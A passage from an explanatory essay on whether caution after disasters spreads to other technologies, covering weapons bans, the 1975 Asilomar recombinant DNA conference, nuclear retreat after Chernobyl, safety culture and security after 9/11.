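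Even the earlier bans have begun to weaken. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* describes concern in late 2025 about states withdrawing from humanitarian disarmament treaties. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that year that they would leave the landmine treaty. All five border Russia, which had never joined it. Sosnkowski had complained a century earlier about a neighbour that stayed outside the rules, and Poland now decided that it could no longer follow them alone.

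### Catastrophe or low cost?

| | Germ weapons | New weapons of mass destruction | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier harm | Gas attacks, 1915–18 | Atomic bombings, 1945 | Mines and cluster munitions |
| What the ban would cover | One named kind of weapon | Anything as destructive as the weapons listed in 1948 | Weapons that select and attack targets unaided |
| What states would give up | Very little in 1925 | Unknown | Weapons that major armies are developing |
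| Binding result | Ban on use in 1925 and on possession in 1972 | None | None by November 2026 |

Germ weapons were the most similar to the weapon that had done the harm, which fits the idea that caution transfers more readily to similar technologies. They were also the easiest to give up, so either similarity or ease could explain the result, and three cases are too few to tell which.

Two other bans suggest that it matters a great deal how much governments must give up. In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, which had not caused a catastrophe and in which few armies had invested much. In 1899 most of the governments at a peace conference in The Hague promised not to fire shells that spread asphyxiating gas, which no army had yet done. Zanders traces that proposal to nineteenth-century laws that protected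 factory workers and the public from poisonous chemicals. If governments could ban gas shells and blinding lasers without a disaster, they might also have banned germ warfare without the gas attacks, although probably not in 1925, when Sosnkowski could add it to the ban on gas.

The 1899 promise also left room for dispute because it named the weapon precisely, covering only projectiles. In April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. German officials argued that this did not break the agreement.

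## Was the caution over recombinant DNA learned from the atomic bomb?

The governments that banned gas shells and blinding lasers gave up weapons that had not yet harmed anyone. In 1974 a group of biologists similarly stopped some of their own experiments, although nobody had fallen ill from them. Some of these biologists compared their position with that of the physicists who built the atomic bomb. If the bomb did make them more careful, then caution learned from a weapon transferred to laboratory research.

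The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by using enzymes to cut and join DNA from different organisms. They can then put the combined DNA into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides.

### From a phone call to a moratorium

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University, attended a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. She described her group's plan to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the result into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor, telephoned Berg to object because he feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and settle in people's intestines.

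Berg was not alarmed at first. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, he knew that many laboratory workers had handled SV40 without ill effects, and that some early polio vaccine had contained it by accident. But after consulting colleagues, he found he could not be certain the experiment was safe, and he postponed it that autumn.

In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a scientific meeting in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that made it much easier to join DNA from different sources. Participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and published their letter in *Science*. The Academy turned to Berg, who was already worried because scientists were calling him for materials for risky experiments without having thought about the dangers.

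In a July 1974 letter, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They asked only for careful thought before scientists inserted animals' own DNA into bacteria. David Baltimore, who signed the letter, later explained that the case against this last kind of experiment was harder to make, and that a stronger demand might have reduced support for the letter. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the moratorium.

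### Matching the precautions to the experiment

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes a disorderly last morning on which they approved a statement that most of the work could go ahead with safeguards. Only four or five voted against it. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

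The NIH issued full guidelines in the summer of 1976. For each type of experiment they set one level of physical containment, which concerned the laboratory, and one of biological containment, which concerned the organism. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the levels:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
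| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
| P3 | The whole laboratory under negative air pressure, so that air leaks in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | The usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
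| EK3 | A weakened strain that researchers have also tested by feeding it to animals |

If someone spilled 10 billion bacteria of an EK2 strain, about 100 should survive. The weakened strains later proved hardier than their designers had believed, so more might have survived.

The source of the DNA largely determined how dangerous an experiment seemed. The organisers at Asilomar considered it fairly harmless to put frog genes in a bacterium, but ranked putting cancer-causing genes in a human virus among the most dangerous experiments. One working group was especially wary of mammalian DNA because such DNA was more likely to carry something that could infect people. The participants also decided that, for the time being, scientists should not do certain experiments under any conditions.

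The rules required a sacrifice from scientists in a highly competitive field, who had already put off important experiments for seven months. Many now had to find space in scarce high-containment laboratories or build their own. The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, after researchers had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), the guidelines put few constraints on research by 2015, and most scientists agreed that recombinant DNA had turned out to be fairly safe.

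### Evidence that the bomb mattered

In the best-known comparison, Pollack called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", because it would be a disaster if one of the agents researchers were handling turned out to cause cancer in people. Fredrickson traces the quotation to the journalist Nicholas Wade's November 1973 article in *Science* on the hazards of microbiology.

Pollack made the comparison to Hiroshima before the moratorium, so he cannot have invented it afterwards to make the decision look wiser. But he probably made it about two years after he called Berg, so it does not show that he had Hiroshima in mind during the call. His wording also refers to viruses already in laboratories and does not mention recombinant DNA.

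Baltimore provides stronger evidence. In 1972 he compared the dangers of biology to the atomic bomb in a lunchtime lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His friends there included physicists who had worked on the bomb, such as Philip Morrison, who had helped arm it for use against Japan. Many years later, Baltimore said that these men had "set a very good example of scientific responsibility" and that the biologists were conscious of the precedent. Although this was a late recollection, the lecture shows that he was making the comparison two years before he signed Berg's letter.

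According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg also looked to the bomb for guidance on what to do next after he called for the moratorium. He studied the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939 that a new kind of bomb might be possible, but he found no precedent that fitted. The letter may have influenced how Berg handled the problem, but it cannot explain why he had stopped his experiment earlier, in 1971.

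Time made the same comparison, writing that scientists had not tried such self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data. The resemblance is slight. The physicists wanted to keep their results from Germany, whereas the biologists published their worries about some experiments and asked everyone to stop doing them. A journalist's comparison is also weak evidence of what the scientists themselves were thinking.

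Grace quotes Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, as saying that the secrecy around nuclear weapons had left some scientists feeling guilty and embarrassed, and that the period became a reference point in debates over recombinant DNA. A few people had also moved from physics to biology, so biologists could hear about the physicists' regrets directly. Leo Szilard, for example, had worked on the bomb with Enrico Fermi and later studied viruses that infect bacteria.

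### Nearer reasons for caution

Several other influences were more recent than Hiroshima, and the most direct was the danger from viruses that biologists were already using. In the early 1960s researchers had found SV40 in polio vaccine that millions of people had received. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs, and some still sucked virus cultures into glass tubes by mouth, protected only by a cotton plug. In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar for an earlier and less famous conference on tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people, but agreed that laboratories needed better precautions.

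Pollack's objection makes complete sense without reference to Hiroshima, because he studied cancer and Berg's group planned to put DNA from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in people. The two kinds of experiment in the 1974 letter also fit a medical explanation, because both involved harms that doctors already knew: antibiotic-resistant infections, bacterial toxins and tumours.

The Vietnam War had made many young scientists question what others might do with their work. Mertz, who called herself a "middle-of-the-road radical", had studied at MIT, where students and professors fought over military research. She worried that her experiment might be a step towards the genetic engineering of people, and Nazi experiments were on her mind. Baltimore had protested against the war and decided that he would achieve more by working on problems in his own field. More recent examples of science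 causing harm included napalm, Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed over Vietnam, and the pesticide damage that Carson had described in *Silent Spring*. Millions of Americans had joined the first Earth Day in 1970.

These influences are hard to separate from the bomb. Atomic scientists founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945 to warn the public about nuclear weapons, and by the early 1970s it was the largest of several groups telling scientists they had a special responsibility. Its former general counsel, Daniel Singer, was married to Maxine Singer, the biochemist who co-wrote the Gordon Conference letter. Before Asilomar, he sent Baltimore a copy of Einstein's letter. A student who learned about scientific responsibility from the protests against the Vietnam War might have been hearing ideas that went back to Hiroshima.

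Fear of being sued also mattered, but it came late. On the last evening at Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to researchers and their institutions if an experiment hurt someone. He recalled that ideas obvious to any lawyer struck the scientists as "novel, shocking and frightening". Berg thought the lawyers changed the outcome, because people who had wanted to carry on as before now accepted that they must recommend something. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the meeting, was disturbed that his colleagues seemed to worry more about lawsuits than about whether they might give someone cancer.

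Many scientists also wanted to keep the government from regulating them. Baltimore told the conference at the start that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that most participants accepted the rules because they feared that federal ones would be harsher. Together, this motive and the lawyers' talk explain much of the vote in 1975, but neither explains why Berg gave up an experiment in 1971, when hardly anyone outside the field knew about it.

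Grace lists the political climate and the memory of the bomb among the factors that seemed to matter, along with liability, the threat of legislation, the earlier conference and *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's story about a deadly microbe. She does not rank them, and the record probably doesn't allow anyone to. Biologists would have had good reason to worry about tumour viruses without the atomic bomb, but it is less clear that they would have raised the alarm publicly about their own work before anyone had been hurt. The example of the physicists, who had mostly spoken out too late, probably made that step easier to imagine.

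### A norm without a method

If caution did carry over from the bomb, it did so as a professional norm that scientists should warn others about their own discoveries and accept limits on them. Norbert Wiener acted alone on the same belief in 1947, when he refused to share his work on missiles. In 1974, the whole field of recombinant DNA research complied when a group of scientists asked it to stop certain experiments.

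The safety measures came from microbiology. The working group on animal viruses recommended rules that the National Cancer Institute already used for tumour viruses, and the airlocks and showers of P4 labs were already standard for work with the most dangerous known germs. The main new idea, weakened bacteria, also came from biologists. Sydney Brenner led the session on them at Asilomar, and that night a group of scientists stayed up to design a safer virus for carrying genes. Nobody copied the treaties or material controls that governments had proposed for nuclear weapons.

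Openness may be one lesson that did come from the bomb. Sixteen journalists attended Asilomar, whereas the bomb was developed in secret. But President Richard Nixon had resigned over Watergate only six months earlier, and Brenner recalled that everybody was worried about seeming to cover something up.

The norm was also unusually easy to enforce. In 1975 only a handful of laboratories could do the work, and most of the leading researchers knew one another. Baltimore told Grace that the NIH then supplied more than 90% of the research money, so a scientist who ignored its guidelines could lose the means to do research. Companies didn't have to follow the guidelines but did, partly because they feared bad publicity. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that the tools are now so cheap and widespread that he finds it hard to imagine another meeting like Asilomar. The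 American and Soviet hydrogen bomb programmes had no common funder that could have stopped both.

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Weapons are the use of recombinant DNA that most resembles the atomic bomb, so if fear of another Hiroshima had been the conference's main motive, we would expect weapons to come first. But the organisers had practical reasons for the choice. Berg and Baltimore both thought the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, on which scientists could agree, and the Biological Weapons Convention seemed to have settled the matter of weapons. Even so, one working group warned about military uses and recommended a treaty against them.

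The omission had a downside, at least in hindsight. Cobb reports that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret biological weapons programme. The conference set careful limits to prevent accidents by researchers who wanted to avoid them, but did nothing to restrict governments that meant to do harm.

### Later attempts to follow the example

Asilomar became a model for other fields, but critics question whether it deserves to be. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that scientists who govern themselves may win the public's acquiescence and protect their freedom for a while, but that in the long run the practice has "engendered reactive distrust". Scientists in the activist group Science for the People made a related complaint in an open letter to the conference. They wrote that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their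 own and that the public had to take part.

Berg and Maxine Singer defended the conference in 1995. They argued that scientists had benefited from being frank and careful, and that the country had avoided restrictive laws. Berg also believed that scientists won trust by pointing out the dangers of their own research before anyone could accuse them of hiding anything.

Later events give each side some support. Asilomar had not reassured everyone. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held angry public hearings and voted for its own three-month moratorium, and by 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. The defenders point out that none of the bills became law, but Berg himself gave much of the credit to Genentech, an early biotechnology company. He thought Congress lost interest in a ban once the company's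 sale of shares to the public showed that the technology would be valuable.

Cambridge offers a better test of Hurlbut's criticism, because its council let outsiders help decide. A board of residents that included a nun and an engineer heard more than 100 hours of testimony and recommended that the research continue under rules close to the NIH's. The Boston area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules helped the industry grow. Public involvement did not stop the science in Cambridge, though one city is not enough to prove that it prevents distrust. Hurlbut's larger claim is harder to test, because later hostility to biotechnology, such as European resistance to genetically modified food, had many possible causes.

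In January 2017, AI researchers borrowed the name and setting of the biologists' Asilomar conference. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, invited them to Asilomar, where they agreed on 23 principles, including one to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Thousands of people signed the principles. Unlike the biologists, the AI researchers did not agree to stop any experiments, and no funder had the power over AI research that the NIH had over molecular biology.

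In February 2025 about 300 people, including social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups, met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. They discussed biological weapons, AI in biology, synthetic cells and the release of engineered organisms. They also discussed "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules, against which people might have no defence. Because they covered so many subjects, they did not try to reach a single agreement. They published 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only about 10% of participants.

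Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) considers this a step backwards. In 1975 scientists made a promise that the NIH could turn into rules. The entreaties ask other people to act and commit their signers to nothing, so a regulator has no promise to enforce. The contrast is fair but slightly overdrawn. The Gordon Conference letter of 1973 was also only a request, but it led to the moratorium a year later because the Academy gave the problem to Berg, and he and his colleagues were willing to stop their own work first.

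## Did the retreat from nuclear power after Chernobyl reach other technologies?

The biologists who put off their experiments in 1974 resumed most of them within a year, but after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, some countries gave up nuclear power, or their plans for it, for decades. If fear of one technology can make governments more careful with others, signs of that added care should appear in the late 1980s, when governments were also writing rules for chemical plants, genetic engineering and nuclear missiles.

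Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986 during a safety test. The core burned in the open air, and for about nine days it released radioactive material that the wind carried across Europe. The Soviet government told local residents nothing for 36 hours, and other countries first learned of the accident from air monitors in Sweden.

### What countries gave up

Italy went furthest. In November 1987 large majorities voted to repeal laws that had made it easier to build nuclear plants, and the government then abandoned nuclear power. According to Business Standard's *Why countries are embracing nuclear power again, decades after Chernobyl*, Italy shut its Caorso plant and stopped building another at Montalto di Castro, while Finland and the Netherlands shelved plans for new reactors.

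In other countries the retreat had often begun before Chernobyl. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open a plant they had already built, and Denmark's parliament ruled out nuclear power in 1985. Sweden held a referendum in 1980, the year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and its parliament set 2010 as the date for closing its last reactor. After Chernobyl the Swedish government planned to close two reactors in the mid-1990s, but it dropped that timetable in 1991, and Sweden still runs six reactors.

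In West Germany, the opposition Social Democrats called for an exit from nuclear power within ten years. The government refused, and new reactors kept opening until 1989. Germany passed its first phase-out law only in 2002. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, twelve years after Fukushima revived the public's fear.

France, Japan and South Korea kept building nuclear plants after Chernobyl, and some of the countries that had suffered most eventually did too. The Kennan Institute observes that the nations nearest Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory than those further away. Ukraine came to rely on nuclear plants for more than half of its electricity. A country with few other sources of power had more to lose by giving up nuclear plants.

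It is hard to say how much of the slowdown Chernobyl caused. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. In the 15 that were democracies in 1985, annual growth in the number of working reactors fell by 0.7 to 1.2 per country after the accident. In the other 19, it fell by about 0.3 at most. The researchers suggest that democracies retreated further because voters and interest groups have more influence there.

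A large reactor takes many years to build, so a country that opened none in 1988 had probably ordered none around 1980. A sudden drop in openings in 1986 must partly reflect decisions made years earlier. American utilities ordered no reactors between 1978 and the 2000s, and they cancelled every one they had ordered since 1974. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than they expected, interest rates were high, and regulators kept changing the requirements while plants were under construction. The number of working American reactors still rose after Three Mile Island because utilities were finishing older orders. *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (*Scientific American*, 2016) makes the same general point.

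Makarin and colleagues also found that British members of parliament sponsored by coal miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but did not speak more often about other questions of public safety or health. In the United States, donations from fossil fuel companies were associated with more votes against nuclear power after the accident, but not before it. These patterns don't prove that money or sponsorship changed anyone's mind, but they suggest why fear might stay with one technology. A rival industry has reason to encourage fear of reactors, but not a general fear of dangerous machinery, which might extend to coal mines.

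### The return to nuclear power

Many of these decisions did not last. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU Nuclear* (2026), and the same month Sweden passed a law to fund new reactors and Denmark began to reconsider its ban. The upper house of the Swiss parliament voted in March 2026 to lift a ban on new plants, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Olaszország visszatér az atomenergiához, Svájc üzemidőt hosszabbít* (2026). That month, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called Europe's retreat from nuclear power a "strategic mistake".

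Italy followed in September, when its Senate voted 81 to 51 for a law that allows nuclear power to return, according to nuclear-news' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026), although any new reactor is still years away. In Spain, which had planned to close all its plants, parties that favour nuclear power won the general election in late November, though Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) notes that voters cared about much besides energy. Germany has not reopened any reactors, but infoLibre's *Italia se suma a la nueva era nuclear en Europa* reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz also considers its exit from nuclear power a serious strategic mistake.

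Governments that changed course said they wanted to burn less fossil fuel and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had made imported gas expensive and unreliable. Chernobyl was no less frightening than before, but doing without nuclear power had become harder. Italy had managed without it for nearly four decades partly because it could buy gas and electricity from its neighbours.

### Chemical plants

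After Chernobyl, governments agreed on two treaties within five months. One requires a country to warn others quickly about a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other helps countries assist each other. Neither covers chemicals, but in 1992 the members of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted a similar treaty for other industries, the *Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents*. It covers preventing and responding to accidents that could harm people or the environment in another country. According to Capacity4dev's *Convention On The Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents (Helsinki, 1992)*, 26 countries and the European Union signed it, and it came into force in 2000.

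The 1992 convention is weak evidence that caution spread from Chernobyl to other technologies. According to the Environmental Emergencies Centre, governments negotiated it in response to a chemical spill. On 1 November 1986, six months after Chernobyl, a warehouse owned by the chemical company Sandoz caught fire near Basel in Switzerland. Water from the fire hoses washed pesticides and other poisons into the Rhine. The river turned red and carried the poisons through France, Germany and the Netherlands, killing hundreds of thousands of fish. According to UN Today (2026), nearly a day passed before anyone activated the river's alarm system.

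In December 1984, more than a year before Chernobyl, gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. In October 1986 the United States Congress made companies tell local communities which dangerous chemicals they kept. The law passed after Chernobyl, but its supporters had been working on it since Bhopal. The European Community had passed its first directive on major chemical hazards in 1982, after a cloud of dioxin from a factory contaminated the Italian town of Seveso. It tightened the directive after Bhopal and again after the Sandoz fire.

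Chernobyl may still have made the reaction to the fire stronger. Protesters in Basel called their own disaster "Tschernobâle", and people who had spent the spring worrying about fallout from another country could see why a poisoned river was an international problem. The nuclear treaties also gave diplomats a recent model for rules on warnings and assistance. But Europe had regulated chemical plants after Seveso without a nuclear disaster, so a fire that poisoned the Rhine would probably have led to new rules even without Chernobyl.

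The negotiators also kept different hazards apart. The 1992 convention excludes nuclear accidents, which already had their own treaties, and accidental releases of genetically modified organisms. Governments that had drawn a general lesson about dangerous technology could have tried to write one set of rules for all of it, but these governments dealt with chemical accidents after such accidents had happened.

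### Genetic engineering in West Germany

West Germany's gene technology law of 1990 is a more promising case, because genetic engineering had not caused a disaster. The Greens, a party that grew partly out of the campaign against nuclear plants, had entered the federal parliament in 1983 and also opposed genetic engineering. Opponents of genetic engineering often compared it with nuclear power, arguing that an altered microbe, like fallout, might spread unseen and that nobody could call it back.

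The sociologist Ulrich Beck developed this comparison into a theory in *Risikogesellschaft* (1986), translated as *Risk Society*. He argued that industrial societies had once fought mainly over how to distribute wealth, but increasingly had to deal with dangers their own success produced. People could not see or smell many of these dangers and depended on experts to tell them what was safe. Beck applied the argument to radioactivity, poisons in food and genetic engineering. In his account, these hazards shared a cause because the same institutions created them all and played them down.

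If Beck was right, a reactor accident was a good reason to be more careful with altered bacteria. He had already made this argument when Chernobyl exploded, with most of the book finished, and the accident gave it a much larger audience. In a foreword added in May 1986, he wrote that his description of a coming danger now read like a plain account of the present.

Work on West Germany's gene technology law had also begun before Chernobyl. Parliament set up a commission on the opportunities and risks of gene technology in 1984, and it reported in January 1987. West German laboratories had followed guidelines since 1978, which officials had modelled on the American rules that came out of Asilomar. Memories of Nazi eugenics gave Germans another reason to worry about genetics, unrelated to reactors.

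A dispute over insulin finally forced parliament to act. The chemical company Hoechst wanted to produce it in Frankfurt with genetically altered bacteria, and neighbours went to court. In November 1989 a court in Kassel stopped the plant, ruling that nobody could operate such a facility until parliament had expressly permitted the technology. Parliament passed a law the following spring. It imposed safety levels and public hearings, but it also gave Hoechst and other companies a legal way to build. Parliament loosened the law in 1993 after complaints from industry and scientists.

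The Kassel judgment did have a nuclear precedent. In 1978 Germany's constitutional court, ruling on a reactor at Kalkar, held that parliament itself must make the basic decision about a technology with such far-reaching consequences. The judges in Kassel applied a similar principle to genetically engineered bacteria. But the principle came from a political conflict eight years before Chernobyl, not from a catastrophe.

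Other countries' laws also point to separate causes. Denmark passed a law on gene technology in June 1986, too soon after Chernobyl for the accident to have been the reason. In April 1990 the European Community adopted two directives that required every member to regulate the field, including France, which was still building reactors. Chernobyl probably helped the West German Greens increase their share of the vote from 5.6% in 1983 to 8.3% in January 1987, which gave critics of genetic engineering more seats. West Germany would almost certainly have had a gene technology law without the accident, though perhaps a slightly weaker one.

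### Gorbachev and the missiles

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader at the time, said that Chernobyl changed how he thought about nuclear weapons, which are more similar to reactors than bacteria are. In an article for the twentieth anniversary, Gorbachev (2006) wrote that the accident "opened my eyes like nothing else" and made it much easier to imagine what a nuclear bomb would do. Experts had told him that a single SS-18 missile could contain 100 Chernobyls.

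In December 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States, which destroyed 846.

Gorbachev was already linking Chernobyl to nuclear weapons less than three weeks after the explosion. In a television address on 14 May 1986, he told Soviet viewers that a nuclear war would be incomparably worse than the accident. He also extended the country's halt in nuclear testing until 6 August, the anniversary of Hiroshima, although the United States was still testing. The historian Vladislav Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, argues that Gorbachev had been hesitating between traditional Soviet policy and his wish to abolish nuclear weapons, and that the accident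 "forced his hand". The evacuations and the huge number of troops reminded senior officials of the Second World War. Soviet leaders had cited that war for decades as a reason to arm, but this disaster came from their own nuclear industry.

Gorbachev proposed on 15 January 1986, three months before the accident, that every country give up its nuclear weapons by 2000. This timing counts against the larger claim that Chernobyl turned Soviet leaders toward disarmament. He cited the date in the anniversary article to refute the theory that the cost of the clean-up had ended the arms race. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace the proposal to a group of officers on the Soviet General Staff who began drafting it in the spring of 1985. Some of them expected the Americans to refuse. But Soviet military studies had found in 1968 and 1972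 that an army advancing across a nuclear battlefield in Europe would lose most of its soldiers to radiation, so senior officers knew about the danger of fallout before Chernobyl.

Gorbachev's decision to negotiate on the missiles separately from space defences, which made the treaty possible, also had more immediate causes. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he had insisted on linking the missiles to limits on Reagan's planned defences in space, and the talks collapsed. He dropped that condition in February 1987. Savranskaya and Blanton credit a memorandum from his adviser Alexander Yakovlev, who argued that Gorbachev had to sign an agreement on the missiles soon if he wanted a larger one before Reagan left office. According to the minutes in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, Gorbachev told the Politburo that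 the talks in Geneva were "coming to a dead end".

Zubok concludes that, among these causes, Gorbachev's plans for reform at home mattered far more than the Soviet budget. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and to end the hostility that justified them. Chernobyl's clearest effect may have been on secrecy. At talks in Stockholm later in 1986, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections of conventional forces for the first time, which Zubok considers essential to the later inspection of missiles. The accident had just shown Soviet leaders how much damage a lack of honest information could do, although Gorbachev had favoured more openness before it.

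This is the best evidence that caution after Chernobyl reached another technology. Gorbachev gave the accident as a reason within weeks, and he had the power to act on it. But the accident strengthened a fear he already had of nuclear weapons, which spread the same radioactive material as a burning reactor. His response doesn't show that the accident made him more careful about less similar technologies.

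### Safety culture

The idea that spread furthest from Chernobyl was a way of managing danger called "safety culture". An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in its 1986 report on the accident. The group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes that ensure that safety issues at a nuclear plant "receive the attention warranted by their significance". Good procedures were not enough if people followed them mechanically. Managers had to put safety above production schedules when the two conflicted, and staff had to keep questioning what they were doing.

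In 1986 the group relied on Soviet accounts and mainly blamed the operators for breaking rules. In 1992 it gave more weight to faults in the reactor's design and widened its criticism of attitudes. According to *Much ado about safety culture* (2006), the revised report found a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated nuclear plants.

Other industries then adopted the term "safety culture". Reiman and Rollenhagen (2017), in *Safety Culture*, list disasters that people have since blamed on a weak safety culture, including the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* and the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Price, in *What makes a patient safety culture?*, recommends the idea to family doctors and traces it to Chernobyl.

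The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts, because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during the launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The investigators concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. A search soon afterwards for news about NASA's safety culture found 1,370 stories, according to ISHN's *Mending a Cracked Safety Culture*.

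Fifteen workers died at Texas City. BP appointed a panel led by former secretary of state James Baker, and its 2007 report mentions safety culture more than 390 times. The panel found that BP had paid close attention to the rate of personal injuries, such as falls, and had mistaken a low rate for evidence that it was also preventing explosions.

NASA and BP, however, became careful because of their own recent disasters, not because of Chernobyl. Investigators used an idea from the nuclear industry to explain those disasters. The *Columbia* investigators also took the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme as a model, but the Navy had developed its strict habits decades before 1986. Both organisations borrowed a method from another industry, but their own accidents made them willing to use it.

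The best counterexample is a questionnaire from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. It drew on the lessons of the space shuttle *Columbia* disaster to help companies examine themselves, including whether they had kept "a sense of vulnerability". One industry did therefore try to learn from a disaster involving very different technology, but companies had to sacrifice little, since they could answer the questions without spending much or closing anything.

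Safety culture probably spread further than the aversion to nuclear power mainly because it lets an industry continue. A country that rejects reactors has to find its electricity elsewhere, and its decision offers no guidance to a refinery or a hospital. Managers can adopt safety culture after an accident to show that they have changed, regulators can ask for it without deciding whether the technology should exist, and it applies to any organisation where people might ignore a warning. The IAEA also had a reason to prefer it, because its founding statute requires it to promote atomic energy as well as to make it safe.

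The idea of safety culture is easy to accept, but it can mean very little. The IAEA's advisers admitted in 1991 that there was no consensus on what the term meant, and they expected every organisation to reply, "But this is what we do already". They added a long list of questions to make the idea more concrete. The sociologist Susan Silbey later complained that people promoting safety culture in complex technologies had borrowed the word "culture" from the social sciences without most of the theory, paying "scant attention to its ideological implications". A company that talks about attitudes may avoid talking about budgets, staffing or who has the power to stop work.

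A diagnosis of weak safety culture is also hard to test, because investigators usually make it after something has gone wrong. If every disaster reveals a weak safety culture, the term may just mean whatever allowed the disaster to happen. Reiman and Rollenhagen's list includes the Fukushima accident, which happened 25 years after the nuclear industry coined the term.

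## How far did the caution that followed 9/11 spread?

On 11 September 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda terrorists hijacked four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Within six years, the United States had new security rules for ports, nuclear plants, laboratories and chemical plants, although the hijackers had used none of them. After Chernobyl, by contrast, most other industries changed their rules only when they had accidents of their own.

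### Air travel

Before the attacks, airlines hired private contractors to screen passengers. In November 2001 Congress gave the job to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), and told it to check every suitcase for explosives. The Federal Aviation Administration gave airlines until April 2003 to fit cockpit doors that could withstand intruders and gunfire.

Earlier disasters had made regulators careful mainly about the kind of attack that had just happened. In 1988 a suitcase bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Scotland and killed 270 people, so regulators concentrated on bombs in luggage. Airlines still trained crews to cooperate with hijackers, who had usually wanted to land and bargain. Passengers could still carry knives with blades shorter than four inches.

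In *Lessons of Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compares the response to 9/11 with responses to earlier aviation disasters, hurricanes and earthquakes. He argues that governments can learn from such events, but only if the people affected organise and someone puts forward new ideas for others to debate. In 2001 the victims' relatives campaigned hard, and experts had been asking for better airport screeners for years.

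The TSA kept reacting to the latest plot. It made passengers take off their shoes because a man had tried to set off a shoe bomb in December 2001, and it dropped the rule only in 2025. Passengers also had to leave large bottles of liquid behind because British police had uncovered a plot in 2006 to use liquid explosives. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, reported in 2004 that more than 90% of the TSA's budget went to aviation, "to fight the last war".

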